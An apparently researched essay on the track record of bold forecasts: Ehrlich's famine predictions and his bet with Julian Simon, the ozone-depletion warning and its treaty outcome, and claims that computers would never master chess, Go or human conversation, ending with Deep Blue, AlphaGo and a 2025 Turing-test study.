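There is little sign that the public ridiculed Ehrlich. His book *The Population Bomb* became a bestseller, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in the 1970s and early 1980s. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but says they "seemed at least plausible at the time". Two bestsellers from 1948 had already made similar arguments. The geographer Pierre Desrochers writes that Ehrlich's book drew little attention at first because it was the latest in a long line of such works.

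David Brower of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, wrote in the foreword to Ehrlich's book that people complained in the late 1950s when he mentioned population in a speech, but a few years later they complained more loudly if he forgot to. Ehrlich's forecast therefore sounded reasonable at the time, and its failure provides little evidence about how often absurd-sounding claims come true.

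The ozone warning met more open scorn, mainly from companies that made or used CFCs. These gases had replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC-powered spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. In 1975 the industry sponsored an American speaking tour by Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist who dismissed the theory as a scare story. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, argued the theory was unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

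Other scientists took the idea seriously from the start. The US National Academy of Sciences reported on it within two years, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. By December 1987 other papers had cited the 1974 article 510 times, according to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987).

### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use and also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the ozone. Rain does not wash them out because they barely dissolve in water. Above about 20 kilometres, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. The atom then takes part in two reactions:

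Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Here O₃ is ozone, O₂ is ordinary oxygen and O is a single oxygen atom. The first reaction turns the chlorine atom into chlorine monoxide (ClO), and the second frees it again. The overall result is

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine is a catalyst, so it speeds up the destruction of ozone without being used up, and a single atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Methane is mainly what interrupts the cycle, by turning chlorine into hydrogen chloride. But on Molina and Rowland's figures, a chlorine atom can be about 10,000 times as likely to react with ozone as with methane, and another reaction can release the chlorine from hydrogen chloride.

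Molina and Rowland also worked out how much CFC would build up. If emissions stay constant, the total in the atmosphere eventually levels off at

total = yearly emissions × average lifetime

In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production. If production stayed constant and CFCs lasted an average of 50 years, the atmosphere would eventually hold 50 years' worth, or ten times as much. With an average lifetime of 150 years, it would hold 30 times as much. Molina and Rowland therefore concluded that concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times the 1974 level even if production stopped growing.

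Waiting for proof was risky because ozone-depleting gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, about 82 percent of it is still there 20 years after all emissions stop. The gases also take time to drift upward, so any damage would keep getting worse for a while after people first noticed it.

CFCs were dangerous because they barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't remove them before they reach the ozone layer. Sceptics pointed out that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air than spray cans do, but most of that chlorine dissolves and returns to the ground in rain.

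### The official estimates

The National Academy of Sciences forecast a particular percentage of ozone loss, assuming that CFC emissions would continue at roughly the rate of the time. Molina and Rowland's 1974 article did not forecast one.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent |
| 1979 | About 16 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

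The estimates changed because chemists were still measuring the reactions. In 1976 they realised that chlorine monoxide could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which keeps chlorine from reacting with ozone, so they lowered the predicted ozone loss. A year later, laboratory measurements showed that a reaction producing hydroxyl (OH) was much faster than chemists had thought. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the forecast rose. Later measurements implied less hydroxyl, so the forecast fell again.

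The estimate of ozone loss changed by a factor of five in five years, a sign that the models were missing something. The missing factor could have made the loss larger or smaller, though someone in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking, because two successive reviews had cut the estimate.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen sharply. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. One hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. For comparison, Rowland (2006) plots ordinary values of roughly 250 to 450 units at four stations from Leningrad to southern Australia.

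A third of the ozone had already disappeared in one place and season, which nobody had predicted. The official forecast was a global loss of 2 to 4 percent in the distant future. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, so scientists were slower to recognize them.

The cause turned out to be chlorine, acting in a way that the models left out:

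1. In the dark Antarctic winter, strong winds isolate the air over the pole. It becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally keep chlorine inactive, react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas.
3. In spring, the returning sunlight splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone.
4. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules join up, and sunlight breaks them apart into chlorine atoms and oxygen. The cycle can therefore continue without single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.

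Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew essentially nothing about reactions on particles in the stratosphere. They had no way of knowing that reactions on particles would cause the greatest ozone losses.

Some scientists proposed other causes for the hole, such as a change in winds that brought up air with little ozone, or nitrogen compounds that formed when the Sun was active. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew from Chile into the polar air to test these explanations. They found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply at the edge of the hole, where ozone fell, and neither alternative explained this pattern.

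Molina and Rowland's warning was right in substance by the standard set out earlier. The industry had denied that CFCs would destroy ozone, and a listener who believed the warning would have stopped releasing them. But the early theory predicted a modest, gradual loss worldwide, mostly high in the stratosphere, whereas the worst loss was sudden, lower down and over Antarctica.

### The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer since

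Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced what the aircraft had found. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which applied in industrial countries from 1996. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the treaty is one of the few that every country has ratified.

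Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and, WMO reports, have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. In their 2022 assessment, WMO and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept the policies then in place. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) notes that the assessment also found factories were emitting more of some of the remaining CFCs and their substitutes than expected. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

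The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The amount of chlorine had hardly changed, but the winds that isolate the polar air were unusually strong in 2026, so the depletion lasted longer.

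Scientists can use models to separate the effects of weather and chemistry on the ozone hole. Paul Newman, a NASA veteran, estimated that the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their peak level. By that estimate, the reduction in these chemicals made the hole about 9 to 16 percent smaller.

This comparison understates the treaty's effect, because without a treaty the chemicals would probably have kept increasing after 2000. In a 2009 simulation led by Newman, they increased by 3 percent a year, and the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. This result can't be checked by observation, and industry might have cut back a little without a treaty. But the chemistry in the simulation had already been tested against the real hole, and even much slower growth would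 have added chlorine every year.

### What Ehrlich predicted

The 1968 edition of *The Population Bomb* opens with the claim that the battle to feed humanity is over. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, quotes the passage. In the 1971 revision, Ehrlich extended the famine forecast from "the 1970's" to "the 1970s and 1980s", but the revised forecast also failed.

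| Ehrlich's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve to death in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million, mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia |
| Nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate | The rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| New crop varieties can buy a decade or two at best | Food per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s |
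| Food production in poor countries will soon fall catastrophically behind population | The share of people who are undernourished fell steeply |

Ehrlich also wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. This forecast is harder to score. As he pointed out, hungry people usually die of a disease they would otherwise have survived, so the total depends on which deaths count as starvation. On a broad count, he might have been right. But the same chapter cites an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, so ten million would not have been an increase.

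His forecast about the death rate is a better test because it does not depend on how anyone classifies a death. The rate had dropped below 11 per 1,000 by 1980. A growing population has many young people, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's health improves. Life expectancy is not affected by the population's age mix, and Reason reports that it rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

Reason gives the share of people undernourished in developing countries as 37 percent in 1969–71 and 8.2 percent in 2024, but the second figure is the UN's estimate for the whole world, including rich countries. The improvement in developing countries is therefore somewhat smaller, though still large.

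Critics have also credited Ehrlich with forecasts that he did not quite make. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* reports that in 1968 he warned that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980. The figure comes from an imaginary history of the future that he published in a magazine in 1969, so a fair record should not count it as a plain prediction, although it does show what he wanted people to fear.

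### What his reasoning left out

Ehrlich was roughly right about population in the short run. He gave a doubling time of about 35 years, which would have taken the population from 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 4.4 billion in 1980, close to the actual number. If that rate had continued, there would now be 11 billion people instead of 8.3 billion.

His larger mistake was about food. Population has grown about 2.4 times since 1968, and each person has at least a third more to eat, so the supply of food has roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from higher yields. World cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to just over 4 in the 2020s. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, at the start of the Green Revolution, as farmers planted new short-stemmed varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

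Ehrlich knew about the new crop varieties and thought it was too soon to judge them. Norman Borlaug, who had bred the wheat, was also cautious, and said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had won only a breathing space in the struggle against hunger. But Ehrlich did not treat his own forecast as equally uncertain. He said the battle was lost before anyone could know how much food the new crops would produce.

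He also read bad harvests and good ones differently. He treated the failures of 1965 and 1966 as the start of the coming crisis, even though drought had caused India's, but attributed the recovery of 1967 largely to good weather. He blamed much of the lack of growth in world food production in 1969 on rich countries, which had deliberately grown less because they could not sell their surpluses. That suggests farmers could have grown more if hungry people had been able to pay. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that many famines happen because people can no longer afford the food that is available.

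Ehrlich wrote that there was "no sign" of poor countries moving to smaller families as rich countries had. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* later reported that births per mother had fallen from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9. It describes these as worldwide figures, though 6 is closer to the average for poor countries at the time. Ehrlich attributed the fall to education, jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of raising children, none of which requires the compulsion he had said might be necessary.

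### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon argued that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, so resources become cheaper in the long run. In October 1980 he and Ehrlich made a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

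In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket had therefore fallen from $1,000 to $423.93, or about 58 percent. Simon had first proposed a stake of $10,000, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, so the loss could have been ten times as large.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, examined how the same bet would have gone in other years. Using prices from 1900 to 2008, they found that Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year periods, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The decade that began in 1980 was among his 15 worst. He would have won in 59.5 percent of 25-year periods.

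These results show that one decade was a poor test, but they are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they appear from the percentages. The periods overlap (1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years), so a single price boom can produce a run of wins for him. The data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in prices. An earlier analysis, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of ten separate decades, as well as a bet over the whole century. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, extended the data to 2019 and disputed that Simon had merely been lucky, though their abstract gives a price fall of 36 percent, which does not match the amount of Ehrlich's cheque.

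Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that a metal's price shows how scarce it is compared with other resources, not how much of it is left. Prices also depend on recessions, speculation and cartels. *Better lucky than good* treats Simon as a short seller, someone who profits if an asset loses value. On that view he took the riskier side, since he could win at most $1,000 but lose an unlimited amount.

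The bet did not test the famine forecast, because the price of tin could have risen or fallen whether or not millions starved. Ehrlich and Simon each wanted to bet on measurements that suited his own theory. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered a second bet, on 15 trends from 1994 to 2004 that included carbon dioxide, average temperature and the number of species. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) recounts that Simon refused because he thought these trends were too remote from human welfare. Carbon dioxide and temperature did rise over that decade.

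### Ehrlich's defence

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb*, which they had worked on together, was even more important than it had been 40 years earlier. They thought the book's worst flaw may have been too much optimism. They regretted including imaginary scenarios, which they considered a tactical error because critics had treated them as predictions.

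The Population Bomb opens with a plain forecast with a date, and the book's scenarios do not excuse it. The best argument in Ehrlich's defence is that the Green Revolution may have postponed the problem. Modern farming uses up groundwater in some regions and depends on fertiliser made from fossil fuels. If harvests collapse when these run short, a future historian might say that Ehrlich was early, but the warning about groundwater is a different claim from the one he made in 1968.

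### Did the warnings prevent the disasters?

A warning can keep its prediction from coming true if people believe it and act. The ozone forecasts assumed that emissions would continue, so the treaty that stopped emissions did not prove them wrong. But anyone whose predicted disaster does not happen can use this defence, so it needs evidence that people took the right action in time and on a large enough scale.

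The evidence for the ozone warning is good because some of the damage appeared before the treaty. Governments then acted on the warning, and levels of the ozone-depleting chemicals peaked and declined.

The defence works badly for Ehrlich because he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If a crash programme did save them, he was also wrong that none could. Lower birth rates could not have prevented the famine he predicted for the 1970s either, because the population grew about as fast that decade as he had expected, and farmers fed most of the extra people.

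Larger harvests did prevent hunger, but the work behind them began long before Ehrlich's book. Borlaug started breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India was importing the new seed by the mid-1960s. Earlier warnings about population may deserve some credit, because they helped persuade governments and foundations to pay for this research. In 1966 the United States also shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India as food aid, without which the drought would probably have killed many more people. Mass famine was a real possibility in the 1960s, but Ehrlich mistakenly called it inevitable just as the new wheat was starting to raise harvests.

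Acting on the two warnings also carried very different risks. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the world would have spent money on different refrigerants and spray cans. Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help (Demsas, 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*). India did sterilise millions of people in the mid-1970s, many under coercion, and they could not get their fertility back when the predicted famine did not happen.

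## What happened to claims that machines would never master chess, Go or conversation?

A claim that machines will *never* do something fails only if a machine succeeds, because it has no deadline, unlike Ehrlich's famine forecast, which failed when its decade ended without the famine. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. In 2025 two researchers reported that people in a five-minute test picked a chatbot as the human more often than they picked the real human. The optimists' best-known forecast for chess was also wrong, because it predicted a computer's success thirty years too early.

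### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, told a meeting of operations researchers that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In the same period, he expected computers to discover and prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would accept as having aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them, by the end of the decade he was forecasting. Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the predictions in 1958.

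Simon based his forecast on what computers could already do. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples, including a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that could play rudimentary chess. He assumed that research would continue at the same pace.

Some experts objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Bellman was objecting to Simon's language, but the chess forecast was clear enough to test, and no computer was close to the world championship in 1967.

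### What Dreyfus said was impossible

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found that early success on easy problems had repeatedly led to bold forecasts and then to disappointment throughout the field. He joked that the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

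The evidence for this pattern was good. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw announced a chess program in 1958, while it still had bugs. Within a year, a philosopher told a conference that machines could already play "a good game". In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A reviewer also praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. But the proof was of an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who wrote around AD 300.

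Dreyfus then made a much stronger claim about what digital computers could ever do. He thought they could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as checkers, but he considered chess and Go "amenable to only a small extent" and everyday activities such as using language "totally intractable".

He gave two main reasons for doubting that computers could play good chess. The first was that people do not find moves by checking every possibility. A player first notices that a rook is undefended or that one side of the board looks weak, then works through particular moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. A program without this sense of where to look would have to search an enormous number of moves, or skip some and risk missing the best one.

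Dreyfus's second reason concerned judging a position. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the board, including which other pieces are in danger. He argued that a program with a simple definition of danger would play crudely, while one that tried to take everything into account would reason in a circle and never move.

Dreyfus claimed that digital computers were the wrong method for achieving intelligence and were already near their limit. But he thought a different kind of computer, perhaps more like the brain, might be intelligent. He also expected that a chess player who could use a digital computer to check moves would be a "formidable opponent". His comparison with alchemy allowed for eventual success, since he pointed out that people did turn lead into gold once they understood the nucleus.

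### The 1967 game and Papert's reply

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the moves under Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. The text supports him, because the sentence comes at the end of a survey of existing programs.

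*MacHack Attack* reports that Dreyfus asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, and CASTAC, an anthropology blog, attributes a similar belief to him. These later accounts go further than his 1965 report, which described an actual ten-year-old who had beaten a program.

The game proved little about championship chess, because Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur and the chess coach who annotated the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) rated him a beginner. But MacHack played respectably in tournaments, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that chess programs had stopped improving.

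Papert, the MIT mathematician who arranged the game, made a better case against Dreyfus in his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one procedure as proof that every procedure would fail, and of never asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. The memo is a hostile draft, and Papert's own field was under attack, but readers can check its arguments without trusting him.

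For example, Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that a computer could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers. That gives

7²⁰ ≈ 80,000,000,000,000,000

sequences, far more than any computer of the time could examine. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion without searching them all. So checkers programs also had to make do with an incomplete search, and the difference between checkers and chess was one of degree.

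Papert also warned against using introspection about how people find good moves to decide how a machine must find them. People feel they grasp a chess position as a whole, but they feel the same about checkers, and Samuel's simple procedure won at checkers anyway.

### Levy's bet and Hofstadter's speculation

In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy was earning £895 a year, and *the history of computer chess part 5 levys bet* puts the stake at £500. In 1978 he won the bet by defeating CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

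Levy had made further predictions in 1973, which JewAge's *David Levy* reprints. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. Citing a "lack of conceptual progress", he was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. He was right about the ten years, because he did not lose a match to a computer until December 1989. But the best programs were already beating grandmasters by then, and a computer beat the world champion eight years later, so both speculations were wrong.

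Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a different mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be one of the "programs of general intelligence", and that if asked to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter labelled this prediction a speculation and warned that his opinions might change. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be misleading him. After beating one of IBM's chess computers in 1989, world champion Garry Kasparov similarly said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which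 he thought impossible.

### How Deep Blue won

A typical chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position based on factors such as the number of pieces on each side. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will always choose their best move.

With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead in chess means scoring 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. But a program can safely skip many of them. Suppose it has found a move that leads to an even game at worst, then tries a second move and finds that the opponent can reply by taking its queen for nothing. It doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. If the program happens to try the best moves first, skipping positions this way reduces the 729 million to about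 54,000 and still gives the same answer.

Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it weakens Dreyfus's first reason. He thought a program had to search everything or risk missing a good move, but pruning skips only moves that cannot change the program's choice. The number of positions searched still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly.

Searching further also made crude scoring less of a problem. A program does not need a perfect definition of danger if it can play out the capture and calculate which side gains. Dreyfus was right that a simple definition misjudges many positions, but he underestimated how many of those mistakes deeper search would correct.

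IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes how, over the next 15 months, the team redesigned the hardware, doubled its calculating power and used grandmasters' advice to improve the program. Three months before the rematch, the programmers found a bug that made the computer count a nonexistent queen. Lake (1997) gives the final machine's speed as 200 million positions per second.

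Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. In May 1997 Deep Blue won 3½–2½ (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*). In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

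A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. The match was also not for the world title, so Simon's prediction came true only with the help of his clause about the rules, and after forty years instead of the ten he had allowed. Later programs showed clearly that machines were the better players. Ten years after the match, programs comparable in strength to Deep Blue ran on ordinary personal computers.

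### Why Go was harder

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Since every point can be empty, black or white, there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, of which about one in a hundred is legal.

Chess is also far too large to search completely, so this number can't by itself explain why computers took so long to master Go, though people often give it as the reason. Dr. Dobb's cites an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon that perfect play by brute force would mean examining 10¹²⁰ games, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Deep Blue won by searching only a minute fraction of them. Two other features made Go harder.

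One difficulty with Go was the number of possible moves at each turn, which averages about 250. The table shows how many sequences a program would have to examine to look six moves ahead without skipping any, and how long that would take at Deep Blue's speed.

| Game | Legal moves per turn | Sequences of six moves | Time at 200 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 7 | About 118,000 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
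| Chess | 30 | 729 million | About 4 seconds |
| Go | 250 | 244 trillion | About 14 days |

Go positions were also hard to score. Counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate in chess, but all stones in Go are alike, and a large group may be worthless if the opponent can surround it. Whether the group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later, so a program that looked only six moves ahead had no good way to tell who was winning.

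In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* published an article about Go by George Johnson. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the game. Hut said that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. Johnson wrote that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as human intelligence.

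Hut described the programs of 1997 accurately, but those programs judged positions using rules that programmers had written by hand. Their weakness was poor evidence of how well later programs would play after learning to judge positions for themselves.

### How AlphaGo won

AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, combined a search with neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers as they learn from examples. David Silver and colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2016. It worked like this:

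1. One network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players to predict the next move. It was right 57 percent of the time.
2. A copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
3. A second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position.
4. During a match, the first network suggested promising moves and the program explored them. It judged the resulting positions partly with the second network and partly by playing quick games to the end.

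To decide which move to explore next, AlphaGo gave each one a score of roughly

Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is how likely the first network thought a strong player would be to choose it, N is how often the program had already explored it, T is the total number of explorations from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and T is 100. A move with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.4 that the program has explored 60 times scores about 0.62. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3 that it has explored only 9 times scores 0.80, so the program looks at that one next. It concentrates on moves that look good but also checks plausible ones it has neglected.

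AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by 4–1. Hut had estimated a hundred years, but it took nineteen. Even specialists were surprised. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier Go programs, had told *Wired* in 2014 that he thought it might take another ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions.

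Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo's first network picked out a few promising moves without checking all the others, which is similar to what Dreyfus had called zeroing in. Dreyfus was right that playing such a game well takes more than counting through moves, but wrong that a digital computer could not do more than that.

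### Descartes and Turing on conversation

René Descartes granted in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that a machine could utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it. But he denied that it could arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

Descartes reasoned that a machine needs a different arrangement of parts for each action, whereas human reason is a universal instrument that works in any situation. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to have enough parts to cope with everything in life. This was a fair description of clockwork, but in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions, so a new task need not require new parts.

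In 1950, Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. In its usual modern form, one player is a person and the other is a computer, and the interrogator must decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would fool an average interrogator in at least 30 percent of five-minute games.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this view, and he spent most of his article answering objections. He suspected that people doubted machines because every machine they had seen was ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they assumed all machines must be like that. This reasoning is close to what Yudkowsky later called the absurdity heuristic.

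No computer had convincingly met Turing's standard by 2000. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled a third of its judges. Critics objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge.

### The 2025 imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people. Some were students at the University of California San Diego, and the rest came through a website for paid research participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human.

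The programs included two large language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, which generate text after learning from vast amounts of human writing. In some games the researchers told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words into questions.

| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
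|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1 without the persona | 38 percent |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36 percent |
| ELIZA | 23 percent |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21 percent |

If interrogators could not tell the players apart, they would choose the program half the time. Both of the newer models passed Turing's easier standard of 30 percent even without the persona, so his forecast was about 25 years early. He also expected a storage capacity of about a billion bits to be enough, but the 405 billion numbers in LLaMa-3.1 take up roughly 6,500 times as much at 16 bits each.

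ELIZA served as a control. Interrogators usually recognised it as a machine, so they were not simply guessing. But it still fooled them in nearly a quarter of games, which suggests that many were not hard to fool.

It is reasonable to object to the persona, because the researchers wrote it and it made a large difference. However, the game is about imitation, and Turing's original version had a man pretending to be a woman. A stronger objection is that the conversations were short and often small talk. An expert with an hour to ask questions might do much better.

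GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent is also odd. Interrogators would be unable to tell a perfect imitation from a person, so it should score about 50 percent. A higher score means that interrogators were looking for signs of humanity that the model displayed more often than real people did. The model was good at seeming human to these interrogators, but they also had a poor idea of how to recognise a human.

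### Does passing as human require understanding?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass any conversation test of limited length without being intelligent. It would store a sensible reply to every possible conversation and look up the right one. Nobody could build such a machine, because even conversations of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would have 10³⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games.

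A real chatbot must do more than look up replies, because it has to answer new sentences. Answering them is evidence of some ability to generalise, but five minutes of small talk is not enough to tell how far that ability extends.

Go is a clearer example of skill without full understanding. In 2023, researchers reported training a program that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in more than 97 percent of games. Their program played badly by ordinary standards, but it exploited positions that KataGo misjudged, in which one group of stones encircles another. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a top Go program without a computer's help during the games. KataGo had mastered Go in the sense that it could beat the best human players, but it misjudged positions that a decent amateur could understand.

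### Which goalposts moved?

McDermott observed in 1997 that many people were rushing to say that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. These people moved the goalposts only if they had treated chess as a test of intelligence before the match and dropped it once a computer passed.

In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue proved him wrong. Longreads' excerpt from a profile of him, *the man who would teach machines to think*, quotes his later response that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that it revealed nothing about how people play. This was not a new concern, as he had cared about human thought since the start of his career.

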